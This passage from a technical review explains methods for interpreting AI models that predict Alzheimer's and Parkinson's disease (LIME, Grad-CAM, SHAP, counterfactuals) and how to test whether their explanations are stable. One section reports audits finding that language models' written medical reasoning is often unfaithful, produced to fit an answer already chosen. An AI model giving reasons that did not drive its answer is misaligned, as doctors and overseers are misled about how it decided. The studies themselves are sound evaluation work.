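1. Make many randomly altered copies of the patient's data. The software can change test scores, blank out patches of a scan or delete words from a transcript.
2. Run the model on every copy.
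3. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original. A common formula is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces the original model's predictions as closely as possible for the most similar copies.
5. Show the simple model's weights as the explanation.

The size of the neighbourhood can determine the result. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.80 for anyone who recalls fewer than six items and 0.30 for everyone else, and a patient recalls two. If nearly all the weight goes to copies with scores between zero and four, those copies all get the same prediction, and LIME gives recall a weight of about zero even though low recall is the only reason for the high prediction. With a wider neighbourhood, recall gets a large weight. A LIME weight therefore describes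 how sensitive the model is near this patient, not why her predicted risk is higher than other people's.

Because LIME makes its copies at random, two runs for the same patient can give different weights. *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease* warns that LIME's explanations also vary with how the software alters the data. Making more copies reduces the random variation. Some developers fix the random numbers so that every run gives the same weights, but this only hides the variation.

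LIME is convenient for text because it can highlight the influential words in a transcript. One study in the review by Vimbi and colleagues used it to show differences in language between people with and without Alzheimer's disease. However, LIME deletes words at random, which produces sentences that nobody would say, and a model's response to them may not reflect how it handles real speech.

### Heatmaps for brain scans

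An MRI scan contains millions of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Calculating a SHAP value for each one can take too much computation, so developers often use methods that exploit the structure of a neural network.

Grad-CAM works with convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a coarse map of where a pattern occurs. The user chooses a label, such as "Alzheimer's disease", and the software calculates how much the score for that label would change if each map in the last layer became stronger. It weights each map by the result, adds the maps together, usually discards negative values, and enlarges the total to fit the scan.

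The enlarged heatmap can look more precise than it is. If the last layer reduces a slice 224 pixels wide to a seven-by-seven grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide. At one millimetre per pixel, that is more than three centimetres, while the hippocampus is about one centimetre across. A bright patch over the hippocampus could therefore come from tissue beside it.

Integrated gradients can give every voxel its own value, called an attribution. The software starts with a baseline, often a black image, and gradually turns it into the patient's scan. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each voxel. A voxel's attribution is the prediction's average sensitivity to it, multiplied by the difference between the voxel's brightness in the scan and in the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the two images.

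The choice of baseline matters as much here as the reference group does for SHAP. On the MRI scans most often used to measure brain shrinkage, fluid looks dark. With a black baseline, the voxels inside an enlarged ventricle barely differ from the baseline, so they get almost no attribution, even if the model relies mainly on ventricle size.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the score for a label. It divides the score among the units in the last layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and continues until every voxel has a share. Different rules for dividing the shares can produce different heatmaps from the same network and scan.

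Occlusion is the easiest heatmap method to understand. The software covers one patch of the scan, records how much the prediction changes, and repeats this across the image. Occlusion works with any model, but it can miss evidence that appears twice. If both hippocampi have shrunk, covering one may hardly affect the prediction, and the map will show neither as important. Martin and colleagues also think occlusion is poorly suited to explaining individual cases, because it mainly shows how sensitive the model is to a patch in general.

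Some newer networks, called transformers, calculate attention weights that control how they combine information from different parts of an image. Martin and colleagues say that developers can use these weights to highlight important regions. But the weights describe only one step inside the network, and later steps can change or discard that step's output. A map of attention weights therefore needs the same checks as any other heatmap.

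Like the heatmaps that Rudin criticises, all these maps show where a model found evidence but not what the evidence was. The software also produces a map whether or not the prediction is right. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) includes maps for two people the model misclassified, one with MCI whom it classified as healthy and one with Alzheimer's disease whom it classified as having MCI.

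A heatmap can sometimes reveal a mistake. In Parkinson's imaging, the model in *Prediction of 123I-FP-CIT SPECT Results from First Acquired Projections Using Artificial Intelligence* uses the first images from a dopamine SPECT scan to predict whether the full scan will be abnormal. The aim is to spare some patients a second scan if they move during the first. The heatmaps were brightest over the basal ganglia, where the loss of dopamine-producing nerve endings shows up, but background noise also influenced the results.

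The model wrongly classified one abnormal scan as normal, with almost complete certainty. The heatmap showed an abnormal pattern in the basal ganglia, while the background mostly favoured a normal result. A doctor who saw the heatmap would have had good reason to reject the prediction. But this is only one case, and the doctor would have to know that the background is irrelevant to Parkinson's disease. The heatmaps from *AGMNet*, another model for Parkinson's imaging, also highlight the expected region, but the researchers did not measure how closely they match it or ask independent specialists to check.

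### Counterfactuals: what would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the patient's data that would change the model's answer. The developer chooses a target, such as a risk below 50%, and the software searches for the smallest change that reaches it. The result might be, "If she had recalled nine items instead of four, her estimated risk would be 49% instead of 70%." The EU Court of Justice has suggested that this kind of statement might be enough to explain an automated decision. But it describes only the model, so, like the Zurich tool's risk score, it can't show whether a treatment would work.

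The smallest change is hard to define because inputs are measured on different scales. The developer has to decide, for example, how recalling five more items compares with having half a cubic centimetre more hippocampus. The same patient can therefore have several valid counterfactuals, and showing only one may suggest that the other inputs don't matter. The search also needs limits, or it may return a counterfactual in which the patient is ten years younger. It may also produce very unusual combinations of scores on correlated tests, such as a large improvement in story recall with no change in word recall.

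Software can also create counterfactual scans. Martin and colleagues describe altering a healthy person's scan until the model classifies it as dementia. If the ventricles grow in the altered scan, the model probably associates large ventricles with dementia. This is more informative than a heatmap because it shows what changed as well as where. But the program may also make changes that don't affect the prediction, so developers should test each one.

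### Similar past cases

Another approach shows the doctor earlier patients who resemble the current one and what happened to them. The software needs a collection of past cases and a measure of similarity. It might compare test scores directly, or the patterns that two scans produce inside a neural network. A neurologist might see, for example, that four of the five most similar patients developed dementia within three years. *REMEMBER* (2025) proposes a retrieval-based system of this kind for diagnosing neurodegenerative diseases.

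Example cases explain a prediction only if the model used them to make it. The k-nearest neighbours method predicts directly from the most similar patients, so showing those patients is a faithful explanation. Martin and colleagues also describe ProtoPNet, a neural network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples learned in training. If a separate program finds similar patients after the model has made its prediction, those patients may be useful evidence, but they don't show how the model reached its answer.

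The similarity measure can also leave out an important symptom. If it uses only age, recall and hippocampal volume, it will match a woman with visual hallucinations to patients who never had any. Most of them may have an Alzheimer's diagnosis, which would make Lewy body disease seem less likely than it is. Past diagnoses can also be wrong, and five similar patients with the same diagnosis may all have been misdiagnosed in the same way.

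### Interpretable models

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method. In a points score, for example, recalling fewer than five items might count for three points, a small hippocampus for two and being over 75 for one. A 70-year-old with poor recall and a small hippocampus gets five points. The report then states how many people with five points in the test group developed dementia. A decision tree is similar, but the user answers a series of yes-or-no questions instead of adding up points.

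Additive models are more flexible. The model learns a curve for each input, and the prediction comes from a simple sum:

score = starting value + f₁(recall) + f₂(hippocampal volume) + f₃(age)

A fixed formula then converts the score into a probability. The doctor can see from the recall curve, for instance, that risk rises sharply below six items and hardly changes above 12. A reviewer can inspect the same curves before approving the tool and question any that make no clinical sense. If the model also includes combinations of inputs, such as recall and age together, each combination needs its own graph.

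Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size as well as its type. *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders* counts random forests as interpretable because their operations are mathematically traceable. But a random forest often combines the answers of hundreds of decision trees, and no doctor could follow them all during an appointment.

Even simple weights are easy to misread. The same review describes a study of frontotemporal dementia that used a model's weights to identify important regions in the frontal lobes, temporal lobes and insula. These are plausible places to find the disease, but a model can also give a large weight to a healthy region if that helps it correct for something unrelated, such as head size. Also, if two recall tests are correlated because they carry the same information, a points score may give all the points to one of them, and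 a reader could wrongly conclude that the other has no diagnostic value.

These problems affect what a doctor might infer about the disease from the model, but not how accurately the doctor can see what the model did. That accuracy is the main advantage Rudin claims for interpretable models.

### Written rationales from language models

Some developers use a language model to put another method's output into words, for example by turning a list of SHAP values into a paragraph for the doctor. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) surveys this and related uses. The paragraph may be easier to read than a chart, but any error in the SHAP values will carry over. The language model may also add reasons that weren't on the list, such as "a pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease". Developers can guard against such additions by checking each input and number in the text against the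 original list.

Checking the rationale is much harder when the language model makes the diagnosis itself. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, repeatedly selecting a likely continuation of the text so far. If it states the diagnosis first, the reasons that follow can't have influenced the diagnosis. If it writes its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, the reasoning can influence the diagnosis, but the model might have given the same diagnosis without it.

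Bilal and colleagues treat chain of thought as a form of built-in interpretability. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees, arguing that asking a model to explain itself can't guarantee that its stated reasons are the real ones.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They change the question or the reasoning and see how the answer responds. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three leading commercial models this way on medical questions. The researchers removed steps from the reasoning, checked whether the position of an answer option affected the choice, and added hints to see whether the models acknowledged using them. They found that the models' reasoning was systematically unfaithful, with weaknesses that differed between models.

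A larger audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), tested 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. Damaging edits to a question changed the final answer in only a minority of cases. Corrupting the reasoning did not change the models' accuracy, and asking for reasoning did not make them more accurate than asking for the answer alone. The audit concludes that the reasoning is largely disconnected from the answer. It also calls for tests on new clinical cases, since published questions may have been in the models' training data. A model can repeat a memorized answer without reasoning, so its reasoning might affect the answer more for an unfamiliar patient.

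Hospitals can't avoid the problem by choosing the most accurate or consistent model. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It found that a model's repeated answers, or answers from different models, can agree even when the reasoning behind them differs or the model produced it to fit an answer it had already reached.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses and reasoning of ten models across 3,033 combinations of case and model, and found that the two scores were closely correlated (0.85). The paper argues that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, but the correlation doesn't show that the reasoning led to the diagnosis. A model that chose a diagnosis first and then wrote a suitable justification would produce the same result.

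Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one side in its title, but it also cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider a different disease, and the reasons it then writes might affect its answer. The explanation would be relevant but incomplete, because it leaves out the hint.

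There is also little evidence about records like those in a memory clinic. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that no existing evaluation framework tests faithfulness on free-text records that follow a patient over time. It argues that checking whether a rationale is complete and correct is never enough, because a model can write a correct rationale that had no effect on its answer.

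A developer could run a simple test on a memory-clinic tool. Suppose the language model suggests Lewy body disease and gives the patient's hallucinations as the main reason. The developer removes every mention of hallucinations from the record and runs the model again. If it still suggests Lewy body disease with the same confidence, the hallucinations probably did not determine the answer. Until a tool has passed many such tests, doctors should treat its rationale as a list of claims to check against the patient's record. The rationale can still be useful, because it may draw attention to a symptom the doctor overlooked.

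### Matching the method to the data and the question

The type of data rules out some methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease* pairs SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation with tables and mixed data, and Grad-CAM and occlusion with scans. It also lists a specialised method for models that analyse networks of brain connections. Developers can also combine methods. An Alzheimer's model described in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* used SHAP to summarise the influence of features, Grad-CAM to show brain regions and LIME to explain individual cases. Users of such a tool need to know what to do when the explanations conflict.

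| Data | The user's question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, blood results and other measurements | Why is this patient's estimate higher than average? | SHAP | The values depend on the reference group and on how the developer handles correlated inputs |
| Measurements or a speech transcript | Which inputs or words is the model most sensitive to for this patient? | LIME | Results vary with random sampling and the size of the neighbourhood |
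| MRI, PET or SPECT scan | Where in the scan did the model find evidence? | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation | The map doesn't show what the evidence was |
| MRI, PET or SPECT scan | Which regions affect the prediction if they are hidden? | Occlusion | It can miss evidence that also appears elsewhere in the scan |
| EEG | Which features of the signal mattered? | SHAP, applied to named features | Doctors may be unable to judge whether the features make sense |
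| Measurements, or a scan if suitable software can alter it | What would change the answer? | Counterfactual | Several answers may be valid, and none predicts the effect of treatment |
| Any data with a large collection of past cases | What happened to similar patients? | Similar past cases | The measure of similarity may ignore an important symptom |
| A small number of meaningful measurements | How exactly did the model reach this result? | Points score, small decision tree or additive model | It can't work directly from raw scans or recordings |
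| Clinical notes or mixed records | What are the reasons, in words? | Language-model rationale | The stated reasons may have had no effect on the answer |

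## Testing whether explanations are stable

Post hoc methods depend on choices that have nothing to do with the patient, such as SHAP's reference group or the size of LIME's neighbourhood. An explanation can also change because the patient moved during a scan or because the developer retrained the model. Stability tests measure the size of these changes. A large change isn't always a fault, so the tester first has to decide whether the explanation should have stayed the same.

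### Which changes are faults

| What differs | Example | Is a changed explanation a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Two scans of one patient on the same day | Yes, but the model is at fault if its prediction changed too |
| The training sample or random seed | The developer trains the same network again | Yes for the tool, since the patient hasn't changed, though the new model may really use different inputs |
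| The type of model | A neural network replaces a set of decision trees | Not necessarily, because equally accurate models can use different evidence |
| The explanation method | LIME replaces SHAP | Not if only the numbers differ, but a conflict over the main reason needs investigating |
| The hospital or cohort | A tool built on research volunteers moves to a memory clinic | Not for averages over patients, which depend on who the patients are; yes for a single patient if the model and reference group are the same |
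| The disease stage or task | Predicting decline instead of identifying current dementia | No, because different questions can need different evidence |

Testers should record the prediction as well as the explanation, to help judge whether instability comes from the model or from the explanation method. Suppose a model treats a hippocampus below 3.0 cubic centimetres as small, and a patient's measures 3.02 on one scan and 2.98 on the next. Her estimated risk jumps from 40% to 65%, and the hippocampus moves from the bottom of the list of reasons to the top. The explanation is unstable but correct, and the developer should fix the model's sharp cutoff. If the estimate had stayed at 40% while the list changed, the explanation method would be the more likely cause.

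Changes in an explanation are harder to judge when they come from retraining. A random seed determines the random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting weights, so retraining with a different seed can produce a different model. If ratings of memory and orientation carry nearly the same information, a model may rely mostly on memory after one training run and on orientation after the next, with no loss of accuracy. Both explanations can be faithful to their models, but a neurologist who sees a new main reason after a software update may think her patient's condition has changed.

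### Measures of change

Local sensitivity measures how much a small change to the input can alter the explanation:

sensitivity(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ for any x′ within distance r of x

Here x is the patient's data, x′ is a slightly altered copy, E gives the list of attributions, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a difference. Testers usually try many copies and keep the worst result. The distance r should reflect real measurement error. For example, if two scans on the same day typically give hippocampal volumes that differ by 0.1 cubic centimetres, the test should cover changes of that size.

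Other measures compare two finished explanations:

- Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.
- Kendall's correlation considers every pair of inputs. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.
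- Top-k Jaccard overlap compares the k highest-ranked inputs in each explanation. It is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one.
- Sign agreement is the share of inputs that push the prediction in the same direction in both explanations.
- Heatmap overlap, or intersection over union, applies the Jaccard formula to images. The tester chooses a brightness threshold, then divides the area that is bright in both heatmaps by the area that is bright in at least one.

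Heatmap overlap falls quickly when a small highlighted region moves. If two heatmaps each highlight a square four cells wide, and one square is shifted sideways by one cell, the squares share 12 of the 20 cells they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. A shift of two cells reduces it to 0.33. Larger regions overlap more after the same shift, and two heatmaps that colour the whole brain overlap perfectly.

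### One patient, two models

Suppose two models assess the same patient using three CDR ratings, her ability to pay bills, and her age. Their SHAP values are as follows, ranked by size regardless of sign:

| Input | Model A | Rank in A | Model B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.30 | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Orientation | 0.20 | 2 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Judgement | 0.12 | 3 | 0.06 | 4 |
| Paying bills | 0.08 | 4 | 0.10 | 3 |
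| Age | 0.04 | 5 | −0.03 | 5 |

Four of the five inputs differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two models rank two of the ten pairs of inputs in opposite order (memory and orientation, judgement and bills), so Kendall's correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The top-three lists share two of the four inputs that appear on either, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5. Four of the five signs match, so sign agreement is 80%.

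A developer who promised "a rank correlation of at least 0.7" would meet that threshold using Spearman's correlation but not Kendall's. The choice of k matters even more. The overlap is 0 for the top input, 1 for the top two, 0.5 for the top three and 1 for the top four. The developer could make the explanations look identical or completely different by reporting only one of these overlaps.

With only five inputs, a high correlation is also weak evidence, because two random orderings have a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15. Sign agreement also counts the trivial disagreement about age as heavily as it would count a disagreement about memory.

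The right measure of stability depends on what the doctor sees. If the screen shows only the main reason, the explanations differ, with memory shown for model A and orientation for model B. If the screen combines the three CDR ratings into one value, that value is 0.62 in model A and 0.56 in model B, and in both models the combined rating ranks first, bills second and age third. The combined display is probably better, since all three ratings come from the same interview.

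### Small changes to an image

In *Evaluating Explainability*, FDA researchers Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose a general procedure for testing explanations. They recommend assessing consistency (their word for stability) first, then plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Developers can test the first three on existing data, so clinicians don't have to assess explanations that have already failed.

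Lago and colleagues demonstrated the consistency test on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Because a computer generated the images, they could change the X-ray dose or rotate an image while keeping everything else the same. They applied two heatmap methods to a network that detects lesions. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see what each contributes, and Eigen CAM finds the dominant pattern in the network's internal maps.

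The network's accuracy stayed stable as the dose and rotation changed, but the heatmaps varied noticeably on all three measures the researchers used, including overlap. This suggests that testing a model's accuracy under realistic conditions isn't enough to show that its explanations are stable. However, individual predictions can change while accuracy over a set of images stays the same, so we can't tell from this result how much of the variation came from the heatmap methods and how much from the network.

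One of the examples rotates an image by 50 degrees, far more than a small positioning error would. For brain MRI, more useful tests would tilt the head by a few degrees, add slight motion blur, or change the contrast as a different scanner might.

Lago and colleagues set no pass mark, because they think developers should justify one for each application. Their order of testing carries a risk. If a model is too sensitive to small changes, a faithful explanation will reveal that sensitivity and so fail the consistency test. The developer might then replace the explanation method instead of fixing the model.

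### Repeat scans of the same person

Repeat scans include the ordinary variation between visits, which artificial changes can only imitate. *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses repeat scans in ADNI data to test explanations. Resting-state functional MRI records how activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together while a person lies still. The researchers trained a neural network to use these patterns to predict scores on two cognitive tests, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the ADAS-Cog13.

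To explain a prediction, they removed the connections of one brain network at a time, recorded how much the predicted score changed, and ranked the seven networks by the result. They then compared rankings from different scans, using Spearman's correlation:

| Comparison | MMSE | ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one scan | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| The same person at different visits | 0.609 | 0.616 |
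| Different people | 0.463 | 0.472 |

A developer who compared only explanations from the two halves of each scan would report almost perfect stability. The comparison between different people is the most informative, because it shows that much of the agreement across visits comes from a pattern most people share. Agreement is only about 0.15 higher when both scans come from the same person. A report listing the brain networks that lowered a patient's predicted score would therefore mostly describe this shared pattern.

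Only 74 people in the study had repeat visits. The median gap between visits was about two years, so some explanations may have changed because the disease progressed. The model explained only about 5% of the variation in MMSE scores and 9% in ADAS-Cog13 scores, and a better model might produce explanations that differ more from person to person. Removing one network's connections also removes its links to the other networks, so the importance scores are not independent. This could increase the agreement between different people.

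Scanning people twice within a few weeks would largely rule out disease progression as the cause of any change in the explanation. *Predicting brain age with deep learning from raw imaging data* (2016) used scans of 20 people taken four weeks apart on the same scanner, and also compared different scanners. Its estimates of how old a brain looks for the person's age were generally more reliable within a scanner than between scanners, and the gap was wider for a neural network than for a simpler statistical method. The study tested predictions, but a developer could compare heatmaps from the same kinds of scan pairs. Bhat and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested individual explanations on repeat scans for this kind of model.

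### Training the same network again

*Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) describes a way to find the brain regions a network needs to classify people correctly. The researchers trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from maps of grey matter, which shrinks as the disease progresses. With the network fixed, they then searched for a mask that would make it misclassify people it had classified correctly.

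A later version of the test restored grey matter in patients' maps until the network classified them as healthy. According to *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), retraining the same network produced different maps of the important regions even though its performance didn't change. The review shows the average maps from five training runs. A researcher who trained the network only once might have presented one of these maps as evidence of where Alzheimer's disease affects the brain.

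Heatmap methods also differ in how much their maps change after retraining. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) summarises a comparison of four methods on brain MRI, in which layer-wise relevance propagation produced the most similar average maps across training runs and the most similar results for the ten highest-ranked brain regions. Occlusion maps differed about ten times as much as those from the other three methods, which the review attributes to occlusion covering a larger area.

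Layer-wise relevance propagation isn't necessarily the best choice. If retrained networks use different regions, a good explanation method should reveal this. We can't tell from repeatability alone whether a method's maps barely change because they reflect something the networks share, or because they reflect the scan's anatomy rather than what each network learned.

### Changing the disease stage or the task

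Guillén and Frias-Martinez carried out the most detailed comparison of SHAP explanations across Alzheimer's tasks. Their NACC data, downloaded in March 2025, covered 53,318 people and 195,196 visits. Their four diagnostic models distinguish healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease, healthy people from people with MCI, MCI from Alzheimer's disease, and all three groups from one another. Four more models make the same distinctions four years ahead.

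Automated software selected the best algorithm for each model. The researchers put all of each person's visits in either the training or the test data, so patterns specific to that person couldn't inflate test accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 89.5% to 98.6% for diagnosis and from 81.4% to 92.6% for prognosis.

For each distinction, they compared the SHAP rankings from the diagnostic and prognostic models. They repeated the comparison using permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the patients and measures how much the model's performance falls.

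| Distinction | SHAP: Spearman | SHAP: Kendall | SHAP: top-10 Jaccard | Permutation importance: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or Alzheimer's | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.66 | −0.26 |
| Healthy or MCI | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| MCI or Alzheimer's | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| All three groups | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Guillén and Frias-Martinez say in their abstract that the SHAP correlations are high for every distinction, ranging from 0.61 to 0.94. But their detailed results include a correlation of 0.39 for distinguishing healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and none as high as 0.94. The abstract omits the 0.39 result, which concerns early impairment, where clinics most need help.

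Permutation importance gave nearly the opposite result. The explanations for telling healthy people from those with MCI agreed perfectly, while those for telling Alzheimer's disease from one other group disagreed. The perfect score probably describes only a few inputs, because the top-ten lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.4. Within a single model, SHAP and permutation importance agreed better, with Spearman correlations from 0.50 to 0.95.

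The researchers also compared SHAP rankings between models that made different distinctions within the same task. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.92 for diagnosis and from −0.14 to 0.80 for prognosis. The lowest was between the prognostic models for healthy versus Alzheimer's and healthy versus MCI. These two models shared only four of their ten leading inputs, a top-ten overlap of 0.25. Guillén and Frias-Martinez attribute this to the varied and weak signals of early disease.

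That may be right, but the study can't confirm it, because several things changed at once. The prognostic model for healthy versus Alzheimer's uses a different algorithm from the one for healthy versus MCI. The prognostic dataset is also much smaller, with 748 records in the MCI group compared with 34,106 for diagnosis. Retraining each model with new seeds and new samples of patients would have helped estimate the effect of chance. If two models trained for the same distinction correlated at only 0.4, for example, a correlation of 0.39 across tasks would be unremarkable.

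The comparisons also generally include only the inputs that both models use. According to the paper's lists, the diagnostic model that distinguishes healthy people from those with Alzheimer's has 37 inputs and the prognostic model has 52, but they share only 27. Most of the prognostic model's other 25 inputs are codes from a genetics consortium. The correlation of 0.91 leaves out those 25 inputs, so it can't reflect how much the prognostic model relies on them.

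Guillén and Frias-Martinez report two further signs of stability, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. All the shared inputs had the same sign in diagnosis and prognosis, but the researchers took the sign of each input's average SHAP value. An input usually raises some people's estimates and lowers others', so much of its effect cancels out in the average. The average change in the size of SHAP values was at most 0.022, but whether that is small depends on how large the values were to begin with.

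Different tasks can call for different evidence, so the low correlations are not necessarily a fault. The high correlations may not be reassuring, because Guillén and Frias-Martinez note that a person's future condition depends mainly on how impaired they already are. The diagnostic and prognostic models may agree because both largely measure current impairment. If so, a neurologist would learn little new from the prognostic explanation.

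### Moving to another cohort

*Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) took models trained on ADNI scans and clinical data and applied them, without further training, to OASIS-3, a separate dataset from Washington University. The clinical data were age, sex, education, APOE4, MMSE score and two tests of speed and attention.

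The MMSE score was the most influential clinical input in both cohorts, but the order of the other inputs changed within each diagnostic group. The MMSE probably stayed first because clinicians use scores like it to make the diagnoses that the model learns to predict.

The abstract gives correlations between SHAP and integrated gradients of 0.94 within ADNI and 0.96 within OASIS-3. These correlations are not evidence of stability across cohorts, because each compares the two methods within a single cohort. Brima and colleagues give no correlation between the ADNI ranking and the OASIS-3 ranking.

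Some change in the ranking was to be expected because about 78% of the OASIS-3 records are from healthy people, compared with 35% in ADNI. If the model and reference group stay the same, a patient's SHAP values don't depend on her cohort, but the average across a cohort depends on who is in it. A fairer comparison would match people in the two cohorts by diagnosis, age and test scores.

A hospital that checked only whether the MMSE was still the leading input would also have missed a drop in the model's accuracy. For the model that used only clinical data, the AUC for distinguishing the three groups fell from 0.879 in ADNI to 0.798 in OASIS-3.

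Brima and colleagues found that the heatmaps changed with the cohort and with how the model combined scans and clinical data. The predictions for the example patients often changed too, so the heatmaps should have changed. The researchers judged the heatmaps from a few examples, which they acknowledge can't show how stable the maps are across a cohort.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagree. Most considered methods to disagree when they gave different top inputs, ranked those inputs differently or gave them opposite signs. But 24 of the 25 thought the numbers weren't comparable, since a LIME weight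 and a SHAP value measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, while rank agreement counts only those with the same rank in both. In the example of models A and B, feature agreement for the top three inputs is 0.67, but rank agreement is 0 because neither shared input has the same rank in both explanations.

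The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. None of the 25 interviewees worked in health care, but a neurologist would have even less basis for choosing, because she can't run further tests on the model.

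The explanation method can also determine which model's explanations appear stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three neural networks to classify chest X-rays and made heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, a second phase of training that adjusts more of the network. They included only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so that corrected mistakes couldn't explain a change in the heatmaps.

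The heatmaps come from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods related to Grad-CAM. Higher figures in the table mean the heatmap changed less during fine-tuning. Pattern correlation compares the brightness of the two maps point by point, without a threshold.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Pattern correlation, LayerCAM | Pattern correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
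| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, as measured by overlap, but DenseNet201 had the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last under both. A company that used InceptionV3 could report only the LayerCAM figure to make its explanations look more stable than a competitor's. The two methods differed most on COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 under LayerCAM and 0.404 under Grad-CAM++.

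Elangovan and Ting conclude that when networks are equally accurate, developers should prefer one like DenseNet201, whose stability hardly depends on the heatmap method. Their pattern correlations undermine this advice, because by that measure ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods and DenseNet201 is the least stable under Grad-CAM++. Each overlap figure compares a method's heatmaps with its own earlier ones, so DenseNet201's similar figures of 0.699 and 0.690 don't show that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ highlight the same parts of an X-ray.

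Some change during fine-tuning is also legitimate, because the networks were learning, as shown by the rise in their AUC from about 0.97 to at least 0.99. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the method, but not that any of the changes were errors.

Elangovan and Ting accept the objection that explanation methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is normal and can be informative. They argue that this is why a result from one method can't support a general claim of stability. They want researchers to test at least two methods that work differently, and manufacturers to name their method in regulatory submissions and repeat the validation if they change it. The proposal for manufacturers is sensible even if the two methods agree, because a doctor who has learned to read one kind of heatmap may misread another.

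### Stable explanations that are wrong

Stability matters because doctors act on explanations. If, with no new information about Ruth, her report gave low recall as the main reason on Monday and a small hippocampus on Tuesday, her neurologist couldn't tell whether to repeat the recall test. A stable explanation avoids this problem, but the reason it gives may still be wrong.

A program that gave every patient the same explanation, such as "memory and hippocampus", would get a perfect score on every measure of stability, and it would often sound plausible in a memory clinic. The brain-network rankings that Bhat and colleagues studied had this problem to a lesser degree, since even different people's rankings were fairly similar. Testers can guard against it by also comparing explanations between patients. Useful explanations should be much more similar for two scans of one person than for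 scans of two people with different symptoms.

An explanation can also be stable because the model consistently relies on something irrelevant. Some of Guillén and Frias-Martinez's inputs record which version of the NACC forms a clinic used. They acknowledge that the stability of such inputs reflects consistent data collection, not necessarily clinical relevance.

Other inputs record whether a person's genetic data are available from a research consortium, which may depend more on when and where the person joined the study than on the state of their brain. Inputs that the researchers class as genetic, including these, made up 22% of the total SHAP weight in the three-group diagnostic model and 35% in the prognostic model. If a model is using data availability as a shortcut, its explanations could be stable across thousands of patients and still give doctors no good reason to accept a prediction.

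### Averaging as a remedy

Developers can make explanations more stable by averaging them, for example by training ten models with different seeds and showing the average attribution for each input. This is justified if the tool also averages the models' predictions. The average of the models' SHAP values is then exactly the SHAP value for the average prediction, provided all the models use the same reference group. If the tool uses only one of the models, the average attribution explains a prediction that the tool didn't make.

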